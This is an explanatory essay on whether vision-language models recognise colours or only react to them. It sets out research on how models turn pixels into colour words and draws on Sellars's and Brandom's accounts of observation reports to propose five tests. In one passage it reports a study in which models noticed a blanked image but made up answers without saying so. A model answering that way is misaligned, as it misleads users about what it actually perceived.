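# Do language models recognise colours or only react to them? Accounts of colour reports and ways to test them

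## The question, and how a model comes to name a colour

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. If someone gives it a photograph of a strawberry, edited so that the fruit is blue, and asks "What color is this strawberry?", it will usually answer "blue". *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models this way on 575 recoloured objects, and each model named the new colour more than 80% of the time. Most of the wrong answers were similar colours, such as gold for orange.

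It is less clear what kind of answer "blue" is. The model may be applying a colour concept to what it is shown, roughly as a person does when they look at the fruit and say "that's blue". Or the word may be only a regular effect of blue input, like the squawk of a parrot trained to say "blue" at blue things. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) and Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, drew this distinction before such models existed. Other philosophers place the boundary elsewhere.

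A *colour answer* is any colour word a model gives in reply to a question, whatever produced it. A *reliable reaction* is a response that regularly occurs when a certain stimulus is present and not otherwise, such as litmus paper turning red in acid.

A *report* is a claim that comes directly from what is present, without inference from other claims, and that is open to challenge and correction. A shopper who looks at the strawberry and says "it's blue" is making a report. If the shopper says the same thing after only reading "blue strawberries" on a closed box, the claim is inferred, so it is not a report. A friend can challenge the report by objecting that it's only the shop's lighting, and the shopper then has to defend the claim or take it back. Litmus paper also responds directly to what is present, but its colour change is not a report because the paper can't defend or withdraw it.

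*Recognition* is applying a concept to something present, whether or not one says so aloud. A sincere report expresses that recognition. A good observer's reports are also reliable reactions, so the open question is whether the model's colour answers are only reliable reactions or also express recognition.

### Three situations that produce the same kind of sentence

A model can produce similar-looking sentences, such as "the strawberry is blue" and "strawberries are red", in quite different ways.

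In the first situation, someone asks a text-only model, a language model that has learned from text and receives no images, what colour strawberries are. It answers "red". The answer comes from a *colour prior*, a learned association between a kind of object and its usual colour, which the model picked up from many sentences that mention red strawberries. Nothing red is present, so the answer cannot be a report in the sense above. It could still be a claim, since people can make claims about the colour of strawberries with their eyes shut.

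In the second situation, a vision-language model is given an image and asked about it, so a report is at least possible. But a vision-language model usually contains a language model, which brings its colour prior with it. If the strawberry in the picture is red, the picture and the prior both favour "red", and we can't tell from the answer which one produced it. The example uses a blue strawberry so that the two favour different words.

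In the third situation, the colour is already in the prompt. A user writes "Here is my blue strawberry. What colour is it?" and the model replies "blue", which it could have copied from the question. A model can copy from the text even when an attached image contradicts it. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models a picture, a question and a false description that supported a wrong answer, along with a warning that the description might contain errors. On a set of general questions about photographs, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, fell from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's barely changed (67% without the description, 68% with it). Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a model can follow the text in a prompt over the image.

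In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked models what either the picture or the caption showed. Models often favoured one source regardless of which one the question was about, and the favoured source varied by model. So if a model answers "blue", we can't tell from the answer alone whether the colour came from the pixels or from the user's words.

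### From image to word

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The strawberry's blue enters the model as a high third number in many of those pixels, and all the model's later processing is arithmetic on the pixel numbers.

The model first cuts the grid into square patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size, which makes 768 numbers per patch (16 × 16 × 3). The model multiplies these by learned weights to get a *vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers that stands for the patch in all later steps.

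The patch vectors then go through an *image encoder*, a neural network made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch in the middle of the strawberry also depends on its surroundings. This matters for colour because the same pixel values could come from a blue fruit in daylight or a pale one under a blue lamp. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), most current models reuse an encoder already trained on large numbers of images with accompanying text. The way people describe pictures has therefore already shaped the vectors before a language model receives them.

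The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the next steps work in Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After the encoder, a small network called the merger combines each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one vector of the length that the language model uses for words. In the version with 8 billion weights, that length is 4,096 numbers. A picture 384 pixels square becomes 144 such vectors. Qwen3-VL also takes image features from three different depths of the encoder and adds them in at the first three layers of the language model, so simple visual detail can reach the language model by a second route.

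The image vectors then join the vectors for the words of the question in a single row. For the strawberry question, some vectors in the row come from patches of fruit and others from "what", "color" and so on. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the language model receives the image vectors just as it receives the vector of any other *token*. Tokens are the units in which language models handle text, and each is a word or a piece of one.

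A few systems leave the encoder out and feed the patches to the language model after a single multiplication. Chen and colleagues trained models of both designs at eleven sizes. In the models without an encoder, the early layers of the language model did the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. These models needed more computation to do equally well on images, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

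The language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-VL's 8-billion version. At each layer, *attention* updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from the positions before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that each layer has many "heads" that do this in parallel and can specialise in different relationships. A model's *activations* at a given layer are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. The model computes new activations each time it processes a picture, such as one of a blue strawberry, using weights that were set in training and stay the same for every picture.

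Somewhere in the model's layers, information about the fruit has to move from the image positions to the position where the answer will begin. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for where this happens in ten models by asking for the main object in a picture and disabling many combinations of attention heads. The transfer happened mainly in the middle and late layers, after the content of the question had reached the answer's position.

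In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced the route in finer detail in Qwen3-VL. They showed the model strips of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then copied activations from one run of the model into another to see how the answer changed. Attention heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word "star" to a region of the image. Other heads carry that location to the position where the answer will begin, and a set of 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 then retrieves what is in the region.

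The model turns what those 32 heads fetch into a word only at a later stage. In a variant of the task, Gandikota and colleagues asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French and Chinese. Changing the language barely altered the heads' output, while changing the picture altered it a lot. When the researchers replaced that output with output from a run with another picture and another language, the model named the shape from the other picture in 82% of cases, and always in the language of its own question. A separate group of heads and the last layers supply the language. The answers in these experiments were letters and shapes, so it is only a reasonable guess that the model produces "blue" the same way.

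Gandikota and colleagues call what the heads return a "concept", meaning content that does not depend on the language of the question. Their use of the word does not show that a model has a colour concept in the sense that recognition requires.

At the end of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If *z*(*w*) is the score of token *w*, the usual formula is

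P(*w* | image, question, answer so far) = exp *z*(*w*) / Σ exp *z*(*v*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. For the blue strawberry the result might be 0.90 for "blue", 0.05 for "purple" and 0.02 for "red" (the figures are invented). The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the row and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

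All this depends on the weights, which come from training. Training on plain text, in which the model learns to predict the next token, supplies the grammar and the colour prior. Training on captions adjusts the weights so that pictures containing blue things make the word "blue" more probable. In training on human feedback, people rank answers, and further training favours the kind they ranked higher. This can change how a model phrases a colour answer and whether it hedges or declines to give one.

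Captions can also come from models. For Qwen3-VL, an earlier model rewrote captions from the web to describe the appearance of objects in more detail. The earlier model therefore probably supplied some of the colour words that Qwen3-VL learned from.

### What a right answer leaves open

Showing a model many coloured objects and counting its right answers does not settle whether it recognises colours or only reacts to them, for two separate reasons.

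A model can name the right colour without using the picture. One that relied only on its colour priors would be right about red strawberries, yellow bananas and green lettuce. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested how far models depend on the image by blanking out the pictures that went with a range of questions. Across nine models and 9,000 cases, the model declined to answer a little under half the time. In another 28%, it showed signs of having detected the blank image but made up an answer anyway. Four in five of those answers did not hint that the image was blank. Models in the Qwen3-VL family declined in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%.

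Testing a model on blue strawberries solves much of this problem, because the colour prior gives the wrong answer there. It doesn't help with the other problem, which is telling whether the model reports colours or only reacts to them. A reliable reaction to blue is, by definition, one that occurs when blue is present and not otherwise, so a device that only reacted to colours would also score well on blue strawberries, and a perfect one would score perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two the model is doing.

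Millière and Buckner describe a more general form of this difficulty, which cognitive scientists call the gap between performance and competence. A system can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because a superficial pattern in the test happens to correlate with the correct answers. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model that calls the strawberry purple may have received a badly compressed image. They recommend using new, carefully controlled test items and examining the internal mechanisms that produce the answers as well as the answers themselves.

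For colour, that means asking more than how often the model is right. Does it infer what follows from "it is blue", such as that the strawberry is not red? Does it avoid committing to a colour when the lighting is misleading? Can it tell which of its own colour answers are reliable? And did its answer come from the colour in the picture, or from the prior or the prompt?

Whether the model feels anything when it processes the blue strawberry is a separate question. The definition of a report covers where a claim comes from and whether others can challenge it, and does not include experience. A baby, meanwhile, may well have a vivid experience of blue without claiming anything about it. The debate over consciousness that Millière and Buckner survey is about whether a system needs a living body, or feedback loops in its processing, to be conscious. The accuracy of the system's colour words has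 no bearing on either point.

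## Why Sellars and Brandom say a reliable response is not yet a report

A person and a device that only reacts to colour may both produce the word "blue" every time they are shown a blue strawberry. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars tried to work out what the person can do that the device can't. The essay argues against the theory that people know certain basic facts, such as the fact that something is red, simply by having experiences, without first having to learn anything. Sellars called this the Myth of the Given. Section numbers below are from the essay.

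### Sensing red and knowing that something is red

Sellars thought the theory confused the sensation of red, which people and animals have without any training, with knowing that something is red. He wrote that a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that the surface in front of it is red and triangular.

In section 6 he set out three statements that defenders of the theory were inclined to accept:

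1. Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense a red patch.
3. People have to learn before they can know facts such as "this is red".

Any two of these statements rule out the other. If sensing red includes knowing that something is red, and nobody has to learn to sense, then some knowledge doesn't have to be learned, which contradicts statement 3. Sellars in effect gives up statement 1. Seeing that something is red may require a sensation of red, but the sensation isn't knowledge.

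That leaves the problem of how anyone gets from the sensation to the knowledge. In section 29 Sellars concluded that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair", which comes with learning a language. He considered the explanation that a child learns to associate the word "red" with many similar things, and asked what the child would have to be aware of for the association to form. If the child must first notice that the things are red, the explanation is circular. If the child must notice that the things resemble one another, the child is already aware of facts about resemblance, and we have to explain that awareness instead. So the association has to form without either kind of awareness.

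Sellars claimed that nobody is aware of things *as* red, or as similar, before learning a language or independently of it. He did not deny that babies have sensations, and he did not think that all thinking is talking. In section 33 he allowed that a report need not be spoken aloud or addressed to anybody.

Sellars also explained why people resist the claim. When we watch a child learning to talk, we tend to imagine ourselves in the child's place, like adults in a strange forest on a dark night. We suppose that the child dimly makes out what kinds of things are there and only needs their names. We can easily think of a model's training on captions in the same way, as if the model had already sorted the colours into blue, red and green and the captions supplied the labels.

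Section 29 gives a good argument against the simple association story. It is a weaker argument that language in particular supplies the awareness, because some other kind of learning might do so. Sellars offered a detailed alternative that he expected readers to find more convincing, rather than ruling out that possibility step by step.

### The thermometer view

Even if a word can become attached to red things without any prior awareness of red, that attachment may not be all there is to the word's meaning. In section 31, Sellars described the tempting view that "red" means red only because it has the grammar of a predicate and people respond with it to red objects in certain circumstances.

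He called this the "thermometer view", a label he took from the British philosopher H. H. Price, one of his teachers at Oxford. Hicks (2020), in *Sellars, Price, and the Myth of the Given*, traces the label to Price's book *Thinking and Experience* (1953). Price was discussing thinking that depends on signs, as when an animal sees dark clouds and prepares for a storm. Such thinking is "tied" to whatever is present. Price's complaint was that the thermometer view leaves no room for "free" thinking, such as reflecting on what storms are like. (Price's own theory gave the basic role to a form of recognition, and Sellars did not accept it.)

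Sellars agreed that "red" would not be the word it is unless people tended to respond to red objects in standard circumstances with something like "This is red." But he thought it was a mistake to treat "means" as the name of a link between a word and a thing. From the sentence "'Rot' means red", an English speaker learns that "rot" has the same role in German that "red" has in English. "'Und' means and" works the same way, although there are no "and" objects for Germans to respond to. We can't learn from either sentence how complicated the role is. So if a model reliably produces "blue" for blue things, we have learned about only one part of the role the word has for people.

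In section 35, Sellars stated the thermometer view more exactly. On this view, someone's "This is green" expresses observational knowledge if and only if it comes from a tendency to say "This is green" when, and only when, they are looking at a green object in *standard conditions*. These are the circumstances, such as daylight and normal sight, in which people can reliably tell colours by looking.

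That is nearly the definition of a reliable reaction, and a model that named colours well enough would satisfy it. Sellars said the view "won't do as it stands" and that improving it requires getting over two "hurdles".

The easier hurdle is that a report must have authority, meaning that it deserves to be believed. In section 32, Sellars compared "2 + 2 = 4" with "This is red". "2 + 2 = 4" is credible whenever and wherever anyone says it, but the credibility of "This is red" depends on the circumstances in which someone comes to say it. The thermometer view can explain this second kind of authority. If a speaker says "This is green" only when something green is there, a listener who can't see the object can infer that it is green. A thermometer has authority in the same way, since we can infer the temperature from its reading.

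The harder hurdle, which Sellars called decisive, is that the speaker must in some sense recognise this authority. (Here "recognise" means something like "know about", not "apply a colour concept to".) The authority consists in an inference from "she said it's green" to "it's green", so the speaker must be able to make that inference too. This takes the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions. The speaker must also know that, in those conditions, saying "This is green" is a sign that something green is present, whereas a thermometer has no such knowledge about its readings.

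Sellars was asking when a statement expresses knowledge, which is a high standard, and people often make reports that fall short of it. A witness who says "the car was green" about a car seen under orange street lamps has made a report, though perhaps not a trustworthy one. Similarly, a model that couldn't tell when to trust its colour answers would fail to express observational knowledge, but it could still have made a claim.

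### The regress objection

Sellars saw that his requirement seems to make observation impossible. Suppose that on Friday Jones (the name is Sellars's, the days are added here) looks at a leaf and says "This is green". For this to be knowledge, Jones must already know that his saying so is a reliable sign of green things. The natural way to learn this general fact is from particular cases, such as saying "This is green" on Monday and Tuesday when the thing was green. But to know on Monday that the thing was green, he must already have known the general fact, which he must have learned from still earlier cases. The same problem arises for those cases, so it seems he could never have started learning it.

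In section 37 Sellars replied that the requirement only concerns what Jones knows on Friday. On Friday he must be able to cite Monday's case as evidence, so he must remember that the thing was green, but he need not have known it on Monday. As a small child he may have said "green" when he saw leaves out of habit, without knowing anything about their colour, and years later he can count those occasions as evidence.

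This reply rests on Sellars's view of the word "know". He argued that when we say Jones knows the leaf is green, we place what Jones says in "the logical space of reasons". We treat it as something he can justify, rather than describing something that happens in him. A person can acquire this standing after a long period of responding only from habit.

The reply stops the regress, but only if people can remember as facts things they couldn't have stated at the time, and it isn't obvious that they can.

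This reply implies that we can't dismiss a model's colour answers just because they began as mechanical habits, since a child's colour words begin that way too. But Jones can cite past cases, whereas a vision-language model doesn't normally keep a record of the individual pictures that shaped its weights. Evidence about its own reliability would have to come from somewhere else, such as the current conversation or text about how well models name colours.

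Sellars still thought that general knowledge rests on observation reports such as "this is green", but he held that those reports also rest on general knowledge about when to trust them. He considered this arrangement rational because people can question and correct any part of it, though not all of it at once.

### John in the tie shop

Sellars had already used a story, in sections 14 to 18, to argue that a speaker must know about viewing conditions to report a colour.

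John works in a tie shop. He has learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. Then someone installs electric light in the shop. John offers a customer called Jim a green tie, but Jim says it isn't green and takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John suggests that the tie was green indoors and has changed, and that perhaps electricity changes the colours of things. Jim says that would be a strange kind of change. When John protests that they saw it was green in the shop, Jim replies that "you can't see what isn't so!"

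The next time someone asks about the tie in the shop, John feels an impulse to say "It is green". He suppresses it, remembers what happened and says "It is blue". This is true, and would be a report if he said it outside, but in the shop it isn't one because he has inferred the colour. He doesn't see that the tie is blue, and he wouldn't say that he does.

Some time later John gives a better answer, "It looks green, but take it outside and see." Sellars explained what John has learned in terms of *endorsement*, which means committing oneself to the truth of a claim. John attributes the claim "the tie is green" to his experience whether he says "I see that the tie is green" or "It looks green", but he endorses the claim only when he says "I see". His experience could be the same in both cases.

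Endorsement can also be partial. Someone who says "the tree over there looks bent" is committed to there being a tree but not to its being bent. Someone who says "there looks to be a bent tree over there" is committed to neither. Sellars thought this gave his account an advantage over the view that "looks" sentences describe coloured patches in the mind. A tie can look red to someone without looking scarlet, crimson or any other particular shade. A person can claim that a tie is red without specifying a shade, but a patch in the mind would presumably have to be some particular shade.

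It follows that nobody could learn "looks green" first and build "is green" out of it. To withhold endorsement from the claim that the tie is green, John has to understand that claim. Philosophers had been tempted to go the other way because of this equivalence:

*x* is red if and only if *x* would look red to standard observers in standard conditions.

Sellars accepted that the equivalence is necessarily true but denied that it defines "red". The equivalence is true because "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look the colour they are, so anyone who understands the right-hand side already understands what it is for something to be red.

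In section 19, Sellars argued that a person doesn't have the concept of green just because they respond to green objects with "This is green" when the conditions happen to be standard. They must also know that these are the right conditions for telling colours. Having one colour concept therefore requires "a whole battery of concepts", including some idea of light, of looking, and of objects that keep their colour when carried outdoors.

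Sellars went further and wrote that there is "an important sense" in which nobody has any concept of an observable property without having them all. Read literally, that is hard to believe, because a child who has never heard of mauve or viscosity can surely have the concept of green. The story of John supports the more modest claim that a speaker needs enough related concepts to distinguish what colour a thing is from what colour it looks.

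Even on the modest version, it is unclear whether John meets section 19's standard for having the concept of green at the start of the story. Before the electric light arrives, he has never had to think about viewing conditions. In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom describes him as already applying the concept. The same uncertainty arises for a model that names colours well in ordinary photographs but has never had to deal with misleading light.

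### Brandom's two parts and the parrot

In his chapter on Sellars's essay, Brandom argues that the essay's main arguments rest on one idea, that observing that something is red takes two abilities. The observer has to respond reliably to red things, and the response has to be a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Critics have disputed both his reading of Sellars and the theory he builds on it.

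Brandom calls the ability to respond reliably a "reliable differential responsive disposition". People share this ability with very simple things. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a minimal sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds, as thermostats and land mines do.

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" when it sees something red, in exactly the circumstances in which a human observer would. Listeners could use the parrot as an instrument and infer from its call that something red was nearby, but the call, in Brandom's words, "means nothing to the parrot".

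On Brandom's account, the parrot has no grasp of how "red" connects with other words. It doesn't treat "that's red" as implying "that's coloured", as following from "that's scarlet", or as incompatible with "that's green". A person who says that a ball is red all over and then that it is green all over has to take one of the statements back, whereas a parrot that says both has only made two noises. What follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out together make up its *inferential role*.

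Some of these inferences are good because of what their words mean, not because of their logical form. *Wilfrid Sellars*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives "This is red, so this is coloured" as an example of what Sellars called a material inference. A person can make it without first adding the premise that everything red is coloured. Sellars was interested in such connections before he wrote his essay. *Pragmatism Inferentialism and Modality* (Brandom 2006) quotes him as recalling that in the 1930s he wanted a theory of concepts that put their role in reasoning ahead of their "supposed origin in experience".

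Brandom separates two parts of the ability to give and ask for reasons. Someone who says "That's red" endorses a claim, and so takes on a commitment that others can ask them to defend. What they endorse depends on the inferential role of "red". In his example, a two-year-old says "The house is on fire." We don't normally take this as a claim, because the child doesn't know what would follow from it or what would count as evidence for it. If a five-year-old says the same words, we may well ask how she knows and what we should do.

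Adults can also be in the parrot's position. Brandom imagines that someone has trained him to sort fragments of old pottery into two piles, saying "ping" for one and "pong" for the other. Every "ping" piece is Toltec and every "pong" piece is Aztec, but he has no idea what distinguishes them. If the trainer told him to say "Toltec" and "Aztec" instead, he would sort just as well without understanding any more. Using the right word doesn't turn a reaction into a report, whether the word is Brandom's "Toltec" or a model's "blue".

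Brandom thinks the second ability can also be trained. On his account, a child learns to go from "green" to "coloured", and not from "green" to "red", by acquiring more reliable responses, this time to sentences instead of objects. The parrot falls short because it has only one response and lacks these others. Brandom's account matters a good deal for language models, because their training teaches them to respond to sentences with other sentences.

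Brandom adds that mastering the inferences is not enough, because other people must also treat the speaker as answerable for what they say. There is no natural point at which a child has learned enough. He compares this to signing for a loan. Some 17-year-olds understand the commitment better than some 22-year-olds, but the community holds only the older ones to it. If he is right, a test can measure how well a model handles inferences, but no score could settle whether its answers are claims.

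Sellars and Brandom disagree about whether John, in the tie shop example, is making a report when he says a tie "looks green". Sellars wrote that "X looks green" is "not only a report", because it also withholds endorsement. Brandom says it isn't a report at all. In his view, John shows an inclination to call the tie green without acting on it or stating that he has it. Brandom uses this to explain why it seems impossible to be wrong about how things look, because someone who hasn't committed to anything can't be mistaken. On both views, a person must understand "it is green" before they can say "it looks green".

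### Two senses of "noninferential"

A report is noninferential in the sense that someone makes it in direct response to what is present, without inferring it. Brandom holds that the report's content still depends on inference. The two claims are compatible because "noninferential" here describes how someone arrives at the report, not what fixes its content.

When a shopper glances at the strawberry and says "it's blue", she does not infer this from anything else. But her remark is about the colour blue because of what it implies and excludes, so its content depends on inference. Brandom concludes that no language could consist only of reports. A colour detector that could output only "red", "green" or "blue" would therefore make no reports, however accurate it became, because nothing could follow from any of these words in the detector's own use of them.

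Brandom illustrates the difference with a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails of vapour, and says at once that there is a mu meson, a kind of subatomic particle. If a colleague challenges this, the physicist may point to the hooked shape of the trail and argue from that to the particle. This later argument doesn't show that the physicist inferred the original statement. The statement was about a particle, not a trail, because of its inferential role. For example, if something is a mu meson, it follows that it is much smaller than a finger, but this doesn't follow if it is a trail.

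A model infers its answer about a colour if it reaches that answer through other claims, such as "the user said it was blue" or "strawberries are red". If it says "blue" and, when asked why, mentions the colour of the fruit's skin, that explanation isn't evidence that it inferred the answer. Neither is the long series of calculations between the pixels and the word. The physicist's remark also has a long chain of causes behind it, including the trail and the image on the retina, and Brandom doesn't count those as steps in an argument.

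A speaker can acquire the reaction and the inferential role in either order. A child usually begins with the reaction, but astronomers inferred that Pluto existed, to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit, before they had telescopes good enough to observe it. So for Brandom, it is no objection to a vision-language model that its language model learned how "blue" relates to other words before it received any pictures. He accepts that someone can have a particular concept without being able to apply it by observation, but he denies that anyone could have only such concepts.

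### Five tests

The grouping into five tests is this reference's own, as neither Sellars nor Brandom lists any. Each test checks whether a model has one of the things that a speaker needs according to their arguments.

*Reliability* is whether the model's colour answers are usually right. It is based on the easier hurdle in section 35, where a report has authority because listeners can infer the colour from it, and on the first of Brandom's two abilities. If a speaker's "blue" had no regular connection with blue things, listeners could not infer the colour from it.

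The *inference* test checks whether the model draws what follows from its answer. If it calls a strawberry blue, it should accept that the strawberry is coloured and deny that it is green all over. The test is based on Brandom's parrot example and Sellars's "battery of concepts" (section 19). A few correct inferences are weak evidence, since a trainer could teach a parrot to follow "red" with "coloured". The test therefore needs many inferences, including some that the model is unlikely to have met in training.

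*Withholding* comes from the tie shop, in sections 14 to 18. The test is whether the model commits itself to "it is green" in good light but holds back when the light is misleading. The phrase "it looks green" proves little on its own, because models learn from a great deal of text in which people use it. A model that has learned to correct for yellow light might not need to hold back, because it could name the right colour immediately. Brandom similarly thinks that learning about an illusion can change how things look, and says that two equal lines in a well-known drawing, one of which normally looks longer, no longer look unequal to him.

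*Self-knowledge* tests whether the model knows when its colour answers can be trusted. This is the harder hurdle of section 35, which Sellars kept in his reply to the regress objection. It demands more than withholding, because John might have picked up the habit of saying "looks" under electric light without knowing that the light had misled him. To pass, he has to know that his "green" is a good sign of green ties in daylight and a bad one in the shop. Brandom doesn't make this a separate part of his account, though he says that observers must know they are applying a concept by responding to the thing itself.

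*Source* concerns whether the answer comes from the colour in the picture. Sellars required in section 32 that a report express the presence of what it is about. In his section 14 example, John fails this requirement when he says "It is blue" in the shop because he remembers how the tie looked outside. A model fails in the same way if it copies "blue" from the user's question or gets "red" from its colour prior.

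The parrot passes the tests of reliability and source but fails the other three. When John says "It is blue" under the electric light, he is right, he knows what follows from that, he has held back from saying "green", and he knows why. He fails only the source test, but that is enough to make his answer not a report.

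## Other accounts of what recognition requires

Some philosophers would not require a model to pass the self-knowledge or inference test, and others would add a requirement that none of the five tests covers. Babies and animals are a useful check on each view. Babies a few months old can sort some colours before they have words for them, and people can train pigeons and bees to pick out coloured targets.

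### Reliabilism and Brandom's compromise

According to *reliabilism*, a belief can count as knowledge because it came about in a reliable way, even if the believer doesn't know that it did. Reliabilists therefore reject Sellars's stricter requirement that speakers know when to trust their own colour words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists David Armstrong as an early defender of this kind of view. In 1973 Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Sellars had used "thermometer view" to name a mistake, but Armstrong thought the comparison helped explain knowledge that doesn't rest on inference.

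In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. Ordinary perception and memory qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. Goldman left the cut-off vague. It has to be well above half but need not be 100%, so it is unclear whether a process that lets a model name the right colour for four out of five recoloured objects would be reliable enough.

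Other philosophers asked how the belief would have changed if the facts had been different. Robert Nozick (1981) required that the person wouldn't have believed the claim if it had been false. A model that calls a red strawberry red only because of its colour prior doesn't meet this condition, because it would also have called a blue strawberry red. But the condition doesn't rule out every case that the source test does. A model that copies "blue" from an honest user could meet it, since that user would have written "red" about a red strawberry.

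Reliabilism does not imply that the parrot knows anything about colour, because Goldman's theory separates justified beliefs from unjustified ones but leaves open what it takes to have a belief about colour. A reliabilist can agree with Brandom that the parrot has no such belief. If a baby who sorts red blocks from green ones believes that a block is red, reliabilists can say that the baby knows it. A Sellarsian would reply that the sorting shows only a reliable reaction, and reliabilism alone does not settle whether the baby has the belief.

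Laurence BonJour (1980) objected that reliability isn't enough even when there is a belief. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, without seeming to see anything. BonJour thought the belief was plainly unjustified.

Goldman later proposed in reply that people make such judgements using mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and that Norman's power resembles processes on the unreliable list, such as extra-sensory perception. Jack Lyons instead added the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system whose workings the person can't follow by introspection, and which develops through both learning and innate constraints. Human vision meets this condition, but a power that Norman acquired suddenly does not.

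Neither reply clearly settles whether a vision-language model recognises colours. People will disagree about whether its colour answers are more like eyesight or a gadget's readings, and it's unclear whether a network's design before training counts as an innate constraint.

Brandom accepts part of the reliabilists' case. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance. She doesn't trust her own eye, so she checks each fragment under a microscope before reporting on it. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom thinks she may know that a fragment is Toltec before she checks, because her colleagues can infer "it is Toltec" from "she believes it is Toltec". Someone must be able to justify the belief, but it needn't be the person who holds it. Brandom still requires the expert to understand the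 word "Toltec", which she does, unlike the man trained to say "ping" and "pong".

Under this compromise, engineers who had measured a model's accuracy could vouch for its colour answers. The model would still have to pass the inference test, but not the self-knowledge test.

Brandom dropped Sellars's requirement because it seemed to turn colour reports into inferences. If Jones has to know that his "green" is a reliable sign of green things, he would apparently have to notice his urge to say "green" and conclude from it that the leaf is green. McDowell, in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, replies that knowing one is reliable doesn't have to work like that. A speaker can back up "that's green" by adding that the light is good for judging colours, or that she can tell a green thing when she sees one. She did not work out the colour from either remark.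 They support her right to make claims about colour at that moment, whichever colour she names.

McDowell reads Sellars as requiring the speaker to know this about herself, so it isn't enough for someone else to vouch for her. McDowell's distinction removes Brandom's reason for dropping the requirement, but it doesn't show that Sellars was right to impose it.

Brandom also argues that reliability alone can't be enough, because how reliable someone is depends on which cases we count. His example is a driver who looks at a real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. The driver is bad at spotting barns in that county but may be good at it across the whole state, and Brandom thinks no natural fact makes one area the right one for judging the driver's reliability. Zalabardo (2017) disagrees in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, arguing that the problem doesn't undermine an account on which noninferential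 knowledge consists in tracking the truth, if tracking is explained in terms of conditional probabilities.

The choice of test pictures affects a model's reliability score, whichever account of knowledge is right. Suppose a model says "blue" for every blue object and for every white object under a blue lamp. If the test has 99 pictures of blue objects and one of a white object under a blue lamp, 99% of the model's "blue" answers are right. With 50 of each, only half are. The score therefore means little unless we know which pictures the researchers used.

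### Function-based theories

When we count "blue" as a wrong answer about a white cup under a blue lamp, we assume that the answer means blue. If it meant "blue, or white under a blue lamp", it would be right. The simplest causal theory can't explain why it doesn't mean that. On that theory, an internal state represents blue if and only if its cause is always something blue. If the white cup also causes the state, then the state represents "blue, or white under a blue lamp", and the answer is correct.

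The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a family of theories that solve this problem by appealing to functions. A damaged gland can have the function of secreting a hormone even when it can't secrete any. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating blue even when nothing blue is there.

Fred Dretske started from a notion of indication that leaves no room for error. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if and only if *C* in fact obtains and, given certain background conditions,

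P(*C* | *R*) = 1.

He then proposed that *R* represents *C* if it has the function of indicating *C*, which it can acquire through natural selection or learning.

Dretske saw a difficulty with this, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them respond to the earth's magnetic field and direct them down to the oxygen-poor mud. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate oxygen-poor conditions, they have misrepresented where those are, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly.

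The same choice arises for the white cup. If the function of the model's activations is to indicate the colours of objects, "blue" is an error. If their function is to indicate pixel values, the activations are accurate, and the problem is how the model puts them into words.

In 1986, Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If it can always learn another way to detect oxygen-poor water, its internal state cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of intermediate signals. Critics objected that this rules out innate perception, and Dretske appears to have later dropped it as a general requirement.

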